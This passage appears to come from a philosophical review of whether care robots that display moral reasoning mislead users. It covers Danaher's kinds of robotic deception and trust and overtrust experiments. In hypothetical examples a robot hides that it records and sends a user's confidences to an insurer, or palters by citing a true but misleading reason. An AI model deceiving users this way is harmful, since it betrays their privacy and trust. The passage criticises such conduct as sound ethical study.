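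Misselhorn points out that in elder care, putting the avoidance of health risks above all else can conflict with a person's autonomy. A robot built only for safety would report every missed dose without considering the man's privacy. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agree that ethics is more than safety, so their approach requires someone to weigh safety against other values when the family sets up the robot. Whether that is better than letting the robot weigh them later probably depends on how often unexpected situations arise.

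Part of the dispute is about names. Fossa, Neely and other machine ethicists, including Alan Winfield, wrote a joint response to the critique (2019). They count machines designed to avoid unethical consequences as artificial moral agents, even if the machines do no ethical reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reserve the term for robots that reason morally without direct human input. Both groups could therefore approve of the improved Plain and still disagree about what to call it. But the label matters if the critics are right that the word "moral" misleads customers.

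### Who answers for a robot that gives reasons

If Fluent keeps the man's secret and he dies, the manufacturer might say the robot made the decision. This excuse sounds more plausible for a machine that talks about its reasons than for a pill dispenser. Sharkey and Sharkey reject it for all robots, because a robot can do only what people have programmed or trained it to do. They cite a study that described robots as deceiving an observer about their route, although a programmer had written the deceptive behaviour by hand. In another study, robots evolved deceptive signals, but people had set up the conditions and the goal.

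The Sharkeys hold developers, programmers and sellers partly responsible for harmful deceptions that they should have foreseen. They think such deceptions can often be foreseen even when nobody intends them. A company that builds a companion for lonely people, for example, should expect some of them to think that the companion likes them. Marketing can make matters worse, as when a robot called Cozmo was described as having "real emotions".

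Misselhorn agrees that robots are not responsible, but she regards some of them as agents because even their programmers cannot predict or control each choice. She discusses the difficulty this creates in the case of autonomous weapons in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* (Misselhorn 2022). Sparrow argues that when such a weapon kills unlawfully, and no human intended, foresaw or could control what it did, nobody is responsible. He calls for a ban on weapons that leave this gap in responsibility.

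The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed a "responsibility advisor" that asks a weapon's operator to accept responsibility by entering a name and duty number. Misselhorn doubts that this is enough to close the gap, because the operator depends on information from the weapon and is unlikely to stay attentive for hours and then intervene within seconds. It also seems unfair that the programmers escape responsibility. A home-care company could copy the idea by having the daughter tap "I accept responsibility for alerts" on her phone. A company can therefore shift responsibility to a customer as well as to a robot, even though the tap would give the daughter no more control over Fluent.

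This complaint applies to Candid at least as much as to Fluent, because Candid really makes a decision, which makes the manufacturer's excuse more believable. Greater moral competence therefore does not solve the problem. A rule that a robot's responsibility never reduces its maker's, which would also make Coeckelbergh's view safer, would work much better and would not require the robot to be silent.

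### Danaher's three kinds of robotic deception

John Danaher, who defends ethical behaviourism, thinks that critics confuse different kinds of deception. In *Robot Betrayal*, he counts a robot as deceptive if it uses a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of such signals, and if this serves some further purpose. The signal could be a remark, a gesture or a humanlike feature, and the purpose may be the robot's own or that of someone else, such as its manufacturer. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about.

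- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. Fluent would be guilty of it if it told the man that a week without his heart medicine was harmless.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks. Critics would say that Fluent does this when it sounds worried and seems to have considered his privacy.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or state that the robot has. Suppose Fluent promises to keep the missed doses between the two of them, but records them and sends them to his insurer.

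Danaher thinks external state deception matters in practice but raises no special philosophical problem, because robots should follow the same rules as people. A nurse shouldn't lie about the tablets either. Of the three examples, the robot's lie about the tablets would probably be the most dangerous to the man's health.

Danaher replies to the critics that superficial state deception usually isn't deception. He thinks people have to judge other minds by behaviour, so a robot that consistently shows affection in all the ways people usually do gives its user the same kind of evidence as a human partner would. Similarly, a user can check whether a robot sees by testing whether its gaze follows him and whether it can describe his clothes, while painted eyes alone are not enough evidence. If a robot is affectionate on some days and harms the user's interests on others, Danaher says it may be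 a false friend because its behaviour is inconsistent, not because it lacks an inner state.

This defence helps Fluent less than it seems to. Fluent may keep showing concern about tablets that the doctor has stopped. That concern wouldn't fit the facts, so the display would be defective by Danaher's own test. He and the critics disagree mainly about a robot whose display of concern never fails, and such a robot would have to be highly competent. The man, however, has to decide what to tell Fluent before he has seen it make a mistake. Danaher admits that people jump to conclusions and that others can take advantage of this. He would have the man observe more of the robot's behaviour, whereas Smids would also let him ask how engineers built it, which could reveal the problem before Fluent makes a mistake.

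The line between lacking something and hiding something is also unclear. Fluent cannot weigh privacy against danger, but its thoughtful-sounding speech conceals the process it does have, which matches phrases to requests. On this description, the speech is hidden state deception, which Danaher condemns. He could reply that concealment is serious only when it works against the user, but it does so here if the man relies on Fluent to judge how dangerous the missed doses are.

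Danaher thinks hidden state deception can be a betrayal. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a purchase, and thick ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. Companies sell some robots as companions or carers, and users share experiences with them, so Danaher thinks these robots should be loyal to their users. The manufacturer is outside that relation. Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, a question he names after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote love letters for another man to use. In the insurer example, Fluent's friendliness serves the insurer.

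Danaher adds that critics who consider all relationships with robots fake cannot easily explain why this is worse than ordinary digital spying. But people who lose money to a romance fraudster feel betrayed even though the fraudster never loved them, and the man might never have mentioned his missed doses if Fluent hadn't seemed to care. If so, the false warmth is part of what went wrong, and it is harder to excuse superficial displays and condemn only what they hide.

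Danaher also considers professional duties of loyalty, like those a lawyer owes a client. He thinks they cover too few cases, but extending them to the makers of care robots seems promising. These duties would protect the man's confidences whether or not he ever thought of Fluent as a friend.

### Whether honesty about the robot removes the deception

In 2011, Scheutz suggested a law requiring robots to keep reminding people that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would prevent attachment, and fear that it might spoil the comfort some people get from a robot pet. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares such technology to stage magic, where an audience can enjoy an illusion while knowing it is a trick. The Sharkeys accept that people who know something about robots can do the same, but think young children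 and older people with cognitive limitations are less likely to.

A reminder may also address the wrong belief. The man probably knows that Fluent is a machine, and he may know that it has no feelings. He can still believe that it has weighed the danger against his privacy, since computers compare things all the time. To correct this, Fluent would have to tell him that its remarks about right and wrong have no effect on what it does. Few manufacturers would want their robot to say so, and he would then have little reason to listen to the remarks. Hidden state deception requires an equally specific disclosure, since he learns nothing about his insurer from hearing "I am a machine."

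Knowing the truth about a robot may not stop people from reacting to it if social cues work automatically, as Nass and Reeves believed. Danaher reports that Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel find this reassuring, because a reaction that doesn't depend on any belief doesn't depend on a false one, so the robot has deceived nobody. They may be right that this isn't deception. But a robot's worried voice could still push someone into a decision they would otherwise have rejected, and they might reasonably object even if they had believed nothing false.

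A display that accurately reports the decision process, like Candid's, does better than a general reminder, but some false impressions may remain. When Candid says that it would rather not go behind his back, it sounds reluctant, although its software may contain only an estimate of how much disclosure would harm him. The stressed robot's voice was misleading in the same way because it conveyed fear when only the urgency was real. Engineers could choose plainer wording, though the robot might then seem less kind.

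True statements can also mislead by what they leave out. Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, whose account of robot deception Danaher builds on, discuss paltering, in which a speaker distracts someone with an irrelevant truth. Candid could do something similar if its manufacturer, afraid of lawsuits, had told the engineers to give privacy hardly any weight. It could truthfully tell the man that the danger outweighed his privacy, and he would think it had made a judgement about him when it had mostly applied a company policy. It would be more honest for Candid to say that the company had decided in advance to put missed heart medicine before privacy. This would be less touching than its original speech, but the man would know to take any objection to the company.

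## Does displayed moral reasoning change how people judge a robot?

Supporters and critics of moral display both assume that it affects how people judge a robot. If the man judged Fluent no differently from Terse, Fluent's worried speech would not earn it extra trust, and critics would have little reason to object that it deceives him. Researchers test this assumption by keeping a robot's action the same while changing what it says, how it looks or what people learn about it beforehand. In these experiments, people have thought better of robots that did something people disliked when the robots gave moral reasons. Friendly manners and extra information have often changed people's opinions very little.

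### Measuring perceived morality and trust

Jaime Banks published a scale for perceived moral agency in 2019. She distinguishes between a machine's perceived ability to tell right from wrong and its perceived ability to act on its choices, which for a robot includes making moral decisions independently of its creators. Someone might therefore believe that Candid knows right from wrong and still see little agency in it, because its programmers decided in advance how it would weigh considerations.

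In *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, Banks captures quick first impressions of a robot called Ray by asking people how far they agree, from 1 to 7, with a single statement, "Ray is capable of morality". They rate "Ray has a mind", "Ray can experience pain" and "Ray is trustworthy" in the same way. Such short statements are easy to answer, but people can interpret them differently. One person might agree that Ray is capable of morality because Ray seems to follow rules, and another because Ray seems to have a conscience.

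In Malle and Ullman's measure of trust, people rate how well words such as "reliable", "competent", "ethical", "sincere" and "has goodwill" describe a robot. Ratings for reliability and competence make up performance trust, and ratings for ethics, transparency and benevolence make up moral trust. *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) used a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"), with a "Does Not Fit" option for words that didn't apply to the robot.

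That option is useful because some people think robots, like toasters, can't be ethical or unethical. Without it, they might choose zero, the same answer as someone who thought the robot was wicked. Ratings of blame have a similar problem. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz had people rate how much blame robots and other artificial agents deserved, using a slider that ran from none to the most possible. In their three experiments, between 23 and 36 per cent of people rejected the idea of blaming a machine. Many of them set the slider to zero, which lowered the average even though they had not judged the robot innocent.

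It is also unclear how well people separate moral trust from performance trust. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that a robot's lapses of integrity lowered moral trust more, while its lapses of competence affected performance trust, as expected if their trust measure works. But when Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) used eight items from that measure in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, people who gave one item a high rating tended to rate all the others highly too. They suggest that "reliable" may belong to both kinds of trust, and people do use the word both for cars that start and for friends who keep promises. A change in moral trust may therefore sometimes be little more than a change in how much people like the robot.

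### When a robot names the norm it served

Suppose Candid tells the daughter about the missed doses after all, and her father is furious. Candid could say that it sent the message because he had missed five doses in a row. That would only be an explanation of why it acted. Or Candid could say that protecting his life mattered more than keeping his secret. That would be a justification, because it appeals to the value the action served. He could fully understand the justification and still think Candid was wrong.

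*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* compares justifications with mere explanations in three experiments with 3,596 people. The robot in these experiments can follow one norm only by violating another, so somebody is likely to disapprove whatever it does. Justifications reduced people's moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations did, even when people directly disagreed with what the robot had done.

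The researchers conclude that people judge the action and the robot separately, blaming the robot for violating a particular norm but also appreciating its general competence to make trustworthy decisions. People judge each other in much the same way. Someone may think a colleague was wrong to report a friend's mistake, but trust her more afterwards because she takes honesty seriously.

This is the best evidence that displaying moral reasoning matters, because the samples were large and the result appeared more than once. It also supports Malle and Scheutz's view that a robot needs to be able to justify itself. Terse would presumably lose more trust than Candid each time it made an unpopular decision, even if their decisions were equally good.

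But the experiments also support the critics, because a justification can restore trust whether or not the robot deserves it. If Fluent repeated Candid's justification word for word, the father would have the same reason to credit Fluent with good judgement, but he would be mistaken.

### A refusal in a burning building

Giving a reason also helped in a study where people worked with a robot, but the benefit took time to appear. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a computer game in which they searched a burning building with a robot teammate for about 20 minutes. Players needed the robot's help to put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot declined to come when needed because it was helping somebody else leave the building, which the player couldn't see. It came back 30 seconds later.

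Half the players got only the message "I'm busy." The others were told why the robot couldn't come yet: "I need to go help someone evacuate the building first." This comes close to a justification because it's obvious that a life matters more than a fire, even though the robot doesn't say so. Players rated their trust in the robot several times during the game, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
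|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Reason given | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

Trust fell steeply in both groups, and hearing the reason for the refusal barely reduced the initial drop. By the end, players who had heard the reason trusted the robot almost as much as before, while the others' trust was still almost two points lower. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to a refusal and only later think about the reason for it.

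The game study was small, with 19 people in each group, and a longer questionnaire gave a less encouraging result. Players filled it in before and after the game, and their scores fell by 6.4 points without the reason and 5.8 points with it. Webb and colleagues point out that only the larger drop was statistically significant, but the two drops differ by about half a point, which is no real evidence that the reason made a difference.

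"I'm busy" is rude as well as uninformative, so some of the players may have resented the robot's manners rather than its failure to give a moral reason. To find out, researchers could add a group in which the robot politely says that it needs to recharge its battery.

Other attempts to repair trust in robots have had mixed results, according to Webb and colleagues and *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, which compares apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence. Webb and colleagues note that when a robot kept letting people down, no apology, denial, promise or explanation fully restored their trust in its integrity. That reaction is sensible. If Candid told the daughter something new every week and gave a moving justification each time, her father would be right to judge it by how often it messaged her instead of by its reasons. Denying the fault may be worse than the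 other responses, since Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that it made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did.

### When explanations make no difference

Wang and colleagues found no effect on moral trust in a study of a robot much like the man's. They showed 176 people a video of a family healthcare robot, filmed from a fictional user's point of view. The robot reminds the user to take medicine at 4 pm, but the user remembers that the right time is 5 pm.

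The video had four versions. In two, the robot answered the user's doubts with details from its records, including that someone had changed the schedule from an iPad through the family's shared account. In the other two, it only stated the time. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was. The sociable robot greeted the user, introduced itself, recalled earlier conversations, showed empathy and gestured as it talked, while the other gave only the necessary health information.

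Neither difference had a detectable effect on how ethical, transparent or benevolent people found the robot. If the four versions had no effect on trust, differences as large as the study's would still occur by chance at least half the time. Strikingly, people who got the full records didn't find the robot more transparent than people who got none.

The records did change what people thought had happened. The share of viewers who believed the user had misremembered the time fell from half without the records to 22 per cent with them, while the share who thought someone else had changed the robot's information rose from under 5 per cent to 35 per cent. So viewers understood the explanation and used it, but it didn't affect their view of the robot's character.

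This result is compatible with the experiments on justifications, because the robot's records were only an explanation of where the time came from, and the robot had no unpopular choice to justify. The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a caring manner earns moral trust, since the sociable robot showed empathy and people found it no more benevolent. However, each group had only about 44 people, so the study could have missed a small effect.

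An explanation can also make a robot seem worse if it isn't believable coming from a robot. Lebrun and colleagues showed 292 Americans a picture of either a person or a small NAO robot holding a box of cookies. The person or robot said it had just eaten with friends, had cookies left over, and wanted to offer one. In half the cases, it also offered two dollars to anyone who ate the cookie. Overly generous offers make people imagine "phantom costs", such as a hidden motive or a risk, and the researchers wanted to know whether an odd explanation adds to the suspicion.

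People found it much more plausible that a human had eaten cookies with friends than that a robot had, with average ratings of 5.5 and 2.8 out of 7. The less plausible they found the story, the more they suspected bad intentions and the less willing they were to eat the cookie. They also had less moral trust and less performance trust in whoever told it.

Lebrun and colleagues measured how plausible people found the story but didn't vary it, so the causation might be reversed. People who already like robots may be more willing to believe anything a robot tells them. Among people who found the story equally plausible, the robot also aroused less suspicion than the human, perhaps because people see fewer reasons for a robot to cheat them.

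If implausible reasons do cause distrust, designers should be careful about having robots copy human reasons. Candid can plausibly tell the man that missing his tablets could put him in hospital, because anyone could give that reason. If it said it had lain awake worrying, he might start to question its motives.

Even an accurate explanation may be a poor guide to how good a robot is. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds and colleagues (2019) built a robot that learned to open medicine bottles from human demonstrations, and showed people different explanations produced by its software. People trusted the robot more when they could watch a live picture of its internal decisions than when they read a summary in words. But the explanations they trusted most didn't necessarily come from the parts of the software that contributed most to opening the bottles. Opening a bottle isn't a moral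 task, but the same could easily happen with moral explanations, and the man may be most reassured by a part of Candid's reasoning that does little to keep him safe.

### Warm and formal chatbots

*Not warm or cold, but appropriate*, a study by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao, suggests that a chatbot's moral manner has to suit the occasion. Dolan (2026) describes the study for general readers in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. In the study, 447 people in China chatted with a text-based chatbot about stress for about six minutes. The chatbot was warm with some people, using expressions of care and emojis, and formal and efficient with others.

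The participants then read a moral dilemma that involved either a risk of death or only lesser harm. The chatbot gave a prewritten answer that either accepted harming someone to prevent greater harm or refused to harm anyone. Afterwards, they rated the chatbot's moral agency, capacity for moral emotions and trustworthiness.

Style alone had little effect. The researchers were surprised that the warm chatbot didn't automatically seem more capable of moral emotion, or the formal one more of a moral agent. When the stakes were low, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion. When lives were at risk, they saw more moral agency and emotion in the formal one, especially if it recommended accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one.

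Zhang and Zhao's experiment had eight combinations of style, stakes and answer, with about 56 people in each. A pattern that depends on several conditions at once is more likely to arise by chance than a simple difference between two groups is. But the result agrees with the experiment in which people wanted Pepper to object more bluntly to searching a wallet than to giving a hint. In both experiments, people seemed to care whether the machine's manner matched the seriousness of the situation.

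### Backstories

People may also judge a robot by what they hear about it before it acts. In *Perceived Morality of Robot and Human Transgressors* (Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues, 2025), 720 people read a backstory about either a robot or a human, then watched a video in which the robot or human pushed a person down. Some backstories were about physical or social feelings, others were about thinking, and a default version served for comparison.

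People thought the robot and the human had acted with similarly high intent, but generally saw the human as more moral. They thought robots with a backstory about feelings knew more about right and wrong, understood emotions better and had more desires than other robots. For humans, a backstory about thinking made them seem to know less about emotions and morality.

The robot pushed a person down in every case, so the feelings in its backstory did not restrain it. People still concluded that it knew more about right and wrong. Advertising a robot's "real emotions" could therefore make its moral judgement seem better, but it could also backfire. People may be angrier with a robot that seems to have known it was doing wrong, although thinking a robot has moral knowledge is not the same as blaming it.

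Banks found that a single sentence about a robot can affect several judgements of it at once. Before 422 people watched a video of the robot Ray introducing itself, she told each of them that it either had or lacked one quality: a mind, moral agency, the capacity to benefit or suffer, or trustworthiness. People told that Ray had the quality gave higher ratings overall than people told that it lacked it, and the ratings for all four qualities tended to rise or fall together. For moral agency, the gap between the two groups was about 0.9 points on the seven-point scale.

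Banks suspects that people use a mental shortcut: if a robot seems to have one of these qualities, they assume it has all of them. This would help explain why people attributed moral knowledge to robots described as able to feel. But nearly all of Ray's average ratings stayed below the middle of the scale, so even people who had just heard flattering things about the robot were mostly unconvinced.

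### What a robot looks like

Appearance is also part of the display, and researchers have varied it while keeping a story's wording the same. In earlier studies of the mine train story, Malle, Scheutz and their colleagues had found that people blame a human more for diverting the train, which kills one miner, than for letting four die, but blame a robot more for letting the four die. Those participants had only read about an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" and could imagine it looking any way they liked. In the new experiments, most people also saw drawings of the robot, which looked either mechanical or humanlike.

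In the first experiment, with 633 people, the human got 20 points more blame for diverting the train than for doing nothing. The humanlike robot got 10 points more for diverting it, and the mechanical robot got 7 points less. Malle and Scheutz tentatively conclude that people find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save several, but only if the robot looks like a machine. People may think of a mechanical robot as more rational and less troubled by guilt.

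The evidence for this is rather weak. In the first experiment, the mechanical robot differed clearly from the human, but a direct comparison of the two robots was inconclusive, because a difference that large would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time. The second experiment, with 941 people, didn't replicate the pattern, and participants blamed the mechanical robot, too, more for acting. A third, with 423 people, found a difference in the same direction as the first, but the result was only suggestive. People also judged an AI without a robot body much as they judged the human, so looking less human doesn't always lead to different blame. Malle and Scheutz had no ready explanation for this.

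In the first experiment, the drawings also had no effect on how trustworthy or intelligent the two robots seemed. If looks matter here, they seem to affect what people want a robot to do rather than how much they trust it.

Looking human can also count against a robot. The "uncanny valley" is the unease people feel about figures that look almost but not quite human. Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, tested whether this unease affects moral judgements. They showed people one of four pictures next to several dilemmas like the mine train story. The pictures showed a man, Honda's clearly mechanical robot Asimo, the android Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, and "iClooney", a blend of Sonny and a human face. People then rated how moral the decision was, from 1 to 7.

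In a library in Finland, 150 people rated decisions by Sonny and iClooney lower than the same decisions by the man and Asimo. An online experiment with 398 people had the same result. Laakasuo and colleagues report a difference between the two pairs of pictures of 1.37 in the library (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 2.51) and 0.81 online (0.26 to 1.36). These figures appear to be sums over two pictures, which would make the average gap about 0.7 points in the library and 0.4 online.

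Online, decisions that followed a rule against killing also scored 1.1 points higher than decisions to sacrifice one person for several. So the agent's decision probably mattered more than twice as much as whether its face was eerie. People respond to appearance, but this comparison suggests they respond more to conduct when they can see both.

Eeriness may not have caused the gap. People find iClooney creepier than Sonny, but they didn't rate its decisions as significantly less moral. Laakasuo and colleagues think the cause may instead have been uncertainty about whether the face belonged to a human or a machine. The experiments used only one picture of each kind, so the results may depend partly on those particular faces.

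The two sets of experiments measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about humanlike robots. Malle and Scheutz asked how much blame a robot deserved for acting or for standing by, and used simple cartoons. Laakasuo and colleagues asked how moral a decision was, and chose pictures that people find disturbing. A robot could look human enough for people to hold it to human standards without looking so eerie that they distrust whatever it decides. For the home-care robot, an obviously mechanical face with a sensible voice may be the safest choice.

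A system may not need a body to seem moral. In one study, people consulted Delphi, a language model trained to answer moral questions, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated both versions high in moral competence and found them trustworthy, but were hesitant about relying on such a system in future. Both versions also fell short by not justifying their verdicts, and justifications are the part of the display with the strongest evidence behind it.

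### What stories, videos and live encounters can show

Researchers can easily change one detail of a written story while keeping the rest the same, and thousands of people can read it. Stories are also the only practical way to study some decisions because, as Malle and Scheutz note, researchers cannot stage life-and-death choices. But readers have to imagine the robot, and the experiments with drawings suggest that their answers may depend on what they imagine. A story can show which reasons people accept in principle, but not whether the man would accept them when the robot has just betrayed his secret.

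Videos include the robot's voice, face and movements, and everyone sees the same robot. However, viewers are judging something that happens to somebody else. The people who watched the healthcare robot had to imagine taking the medicine, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may react differently to a robot in front of them.

Banks tested this by running the same experiment on video and live. In the video version, 400 people watched either Ray or a woman introduce themselves in nearly the same words. Some had first looked at a magazine cover about good and decent robots, and others at a fashion magazine. The cover about decent robots raised Ray's average rating for mind, morality, capacity to suffer and trustworthiness from 2.8 to 3.0 out of 7. The woman's average was well above 5.

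When 42 students met Ray or the woman in person, the cover had no effect. The four ratings of the robot were also no longer correlated, so a student who thought Ray had a mind didn't necessarily think it was moral or trustworthy. The hiss of the compressed air that moves Ray's body distracted many students, as did its staring or darting eyes. Banks suggests that the live encounter may have made people think harder about what they were seeing, and that researchers who care about live encounters should perhaps study only those.

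This recommendation may go too far. The students were younger and more international than the online participants, and most of them studied information science. Only about 20 can have met the robot, and in a group that small, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.4 to be statistically significant. Some of the correlations on video were weaker than that, so they could have been just as strong in the laboratory without being statistically significant.

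The robot's average rating in person was 3.0, almost the same as on video. The woman's rating changed much more, falling to 4.1, probably because she was imitating Ray's stiff manner and the students found her awkward. Videos may therefore give a fair idea of how moral a robot seems on average, even if they are less reliable for studying how people form that impression.

The timing of researchers' questions may matter as much as how they present the robot. In the firefighting game, if Webb and colleagues had asked about trust only once, just after the refusal, giving a reason would have seemed almost useless. They found the benefit only because they kept asking. In most experiments on moral display, researchers ask people once, a few minutes after they first see the robot. Such experiments could miss the effect of a justification that works slowly, and could also overrate a speech that people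 like at first but later find irritating.

Most of these experiments also cannot compare the effect of a robot's display with the effect of its competence, because the researchers scripted the robot's behaviour and people saw too little of it to notice poor judgement. Researchers could instead place Candid, Terse, Fluent and Plain in different households for a few months and ask people every week how ethical their robot was. Halfway through, they could change a fact that ought to change the robot's behaviour, for example by having the doctor stop a harmless vitamin tablet. If Fluent kept its high ratings despite continuing to express concern about the stopped tablet, that would be good evidence that appearance counts for more than competence in people's judgements. If its ratings fell below Terse's, that would at least show that people can learn to distinguish competence from appearance.

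## Do people rely on robots that only seem ethical?

Whether a robot's display of moral reasoning endangers anyone depends on reliance, which means what people tell the robot, what they let it decide and what they stop checking. A rating records someone's attitude to the robot, which may not match their reliance on it. The man could give Fluent top marks for honesty and still phone his doctor before doing what it suggested, or he could think poorly of it and follow its suggestions every evening because it is in the kitchen and easier to consult than his doctor.

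### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude toward a robot. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) defines trustworthiness, which is a property of the robot, as whatever makes an agent a well-placed target for trust, such as its abilities, reliability and safety. If the man trusts the robot more than its competence warrants, his trust is misplaced. Researchers also call this overtrust, and the opposite error undertrust. Terse probably suffers from undertrust.

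Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (De Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles on trust in robots. Ten never defined trust, and nine measured it with questions the researchers had written themselves, such as how trustworthy the robot appeared. Researchers can't tell from the answers to such a question whether people rely on robots that only appear trustworthy.

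Wang and colleagues came a little closer to measuring reliance in their video study of the robot whose medicine reminder contradicts the user's memory. They also asked the 176 viewers when they would take the medicine in the user's place, and 113 chose the robot's time while 53 chose the time the user remembered. Wang and colleagues see a tendency to overtrust the robot, because viewers often sided with it even when they suspected a malfunction or thought someone had changed its settings. Trusting an electronic schedule over one's memory can be sensible, but it is harder to justify if one suspects tampering.

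Among viewers who chose one of the two times, 74 per cent followed the sociable robot and 62 per cent followed the curt one. In a study this small, that difference could easily be due to chance. Detecting it reliably would require roughly 230 people in each group, and Wang and colleagues had just over 80. The study therefore neither shows nor rules out that a caring manner increases reliance, and nobody in it actually took any medicine.

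### How a display can raise expected harm

An invented example shows how a display of moral reasoning could do harm without making the robot's decisions any worse. Suppose 100 decisions with a moral side come up in the man's home in a year, and the robot would handle 70 per cent of them well. If it spoke plainly, he would guess that it handles 60 per cent well and let it make 20 of the decisions. If it spoke as Fluent does, he would guess 90 per cent and let it make 60. He takes the rest to his daughter or his doctor, who get 10 per cent of those wrong.

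| | Plain speech | Moral display |
|---|---|---|
| His estimate minus the robot's real success rate | −10 points | +20 points |
| Mistakes by the robot | 6 of 20 | 18 of 60 |
| Mistakes by daughter or doctor | 8 of 80 | 4 of 40 |
| Total mistakes | 14 | 22 |

The display leads him to hand over 40 more decisions to the robot, whose error rate is 20 percentage points higher than that of whoever would otherwise have decided, so it results in eight extra mistakes. In general, the number of extra mistakes equals the number of extra decisions handed over multiplied by the difference in error rates. If the mistakes are about equally serious, expected harm rises in proportion to their number.

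Trust also affects how well he checks the robot's work. If he catches half its mistakes when he is wary of it, but only a tenth when he finds it charming, the totals become 11 and about 20.

By the same arithmetic, if the man had nobody to ask and got 40 per cent of such decisions wrong by himself, he would make 38 mistakes with the plain robot and 34 with the charming one, before any checking. His misplaced trust would then leave him slightly better off. Whether a display is dangerous therefore depends partly on what the robot replaces, which a manufacturer selling to thousands of households can't know for each one.

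### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known evidence that people act on misplaced trust comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) let people see how well a robot guided them in an ordinary task, then observed whether they followed it in an apparent emergency. The 42 volunteers were mostly college students and didn't know the purpose of the research, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*

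A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. With others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. Once the door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteers opened the door and saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing them towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in by.

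Everyone followed the robot, however badly it had done before, though Robinette had expected people to ignore one that had already failed them. They questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some obeyed when it pointed them to a dark room blocked by furniture. According to Georgia Tech, people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. Experiments done in calm conditions, which include nearly all research on robots' displays of moral reasoning, may therefore underestimate how much people rely on a robot under pressure.

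The experiment tested trust in the robot's guidance. The volunteers had to believe that the robot knew the way out, but they didn't need any opinion about its honesty or values, and it displayed no moral reasoning. The researchers suspect that it became an authority figure. Some volunteers may also have reasonably assumed that a university wouldn't leave a dangerous robot running in a corridor. Alan Wagner, who worked on the experiment, still held years later that people tend to overtrust robots (Wagner, 2024, summary of the talk *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*).

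If people follow a robot that has just walked in circles, moral talk may do little to increase their reliance on it in an emergency. Moral talk could matter more in slow decisions like the man's, where he has time to wonder whether the robot means well.

### Attention that makes up for mistakes

Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, tested whether a robot's manner can hide poor performance. Eighty students took turns with a robotic dog to search an outdoor area for cubes marked with symbols, which they needed to decode a two-word message. The dog found useful cubes for some students, but for others it stopped at useless cubes or missed useful ones. The researchers also varied how attentive the dog was. The attentive dog followed the student around, ran and hopped when the student found a relevant cube, and lowered its head when the cube was irrelevant, while the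 inattentive dog kept its distance and didn't react. A hidden researcher controlled the dog throughout.

Students who worked with the attentive but incompetent dog trusted its abilities about as much as students who worked with a competent one. When the dog was not attentive, incompetence lowered trust substantially. This is close to what critics fear from Fluent, because the dog's sympathy had nothing to do with how well it searched. But Manor and colleagues measured trust by asking students about it. Nobody had to choose between the dog's cube and their own, and a failed search only wasted the students' time.

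According to a second-hand account in Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes*, people became less willing to accept the humanoid robot Pepper's recommendations after it made errors, whether it nodded and gestured or stood still. This is some evidence against the idea that charm keeps people relying on an unreliable robot, since accepting a recommendation is closer to reliance than giving a rating is.

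Trust can also recover when it shouldn't. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), a robot made deliberate errors while helping people with a bathing task. Younger adults trusted it less at first, but their trust returned to its starting level while the errors continued. Their trust stayed low when a robot made errors in a feeding task. Perhaps people get used to mistakes that turn out to be harmless. That would be reasonable for minor bathing errors, but less so for a robot that reveals small secrets, because it might later reveal a serious one.

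People seem to react strongly when a failure looks like a moral one. In *Do Humans Trust Robots that Violate Moral Trust?* (2024), Khavas and colleagues had 100 people work online with a robot to search for targets. The robot sometimes let its partner down through poor performance and sometimes through disloyalty. The human lost as much either way, but disloyalty reduced trust more. This finding should reassure critics a little, since users who catch a robot betraying them probably won't forgive it just because it talks well. But the participants could see what the robot had done, whereas the man wouldn't know to distrust Fluent if it secretly sent his confidences to his insurer.

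### Moral advice from a chatbot

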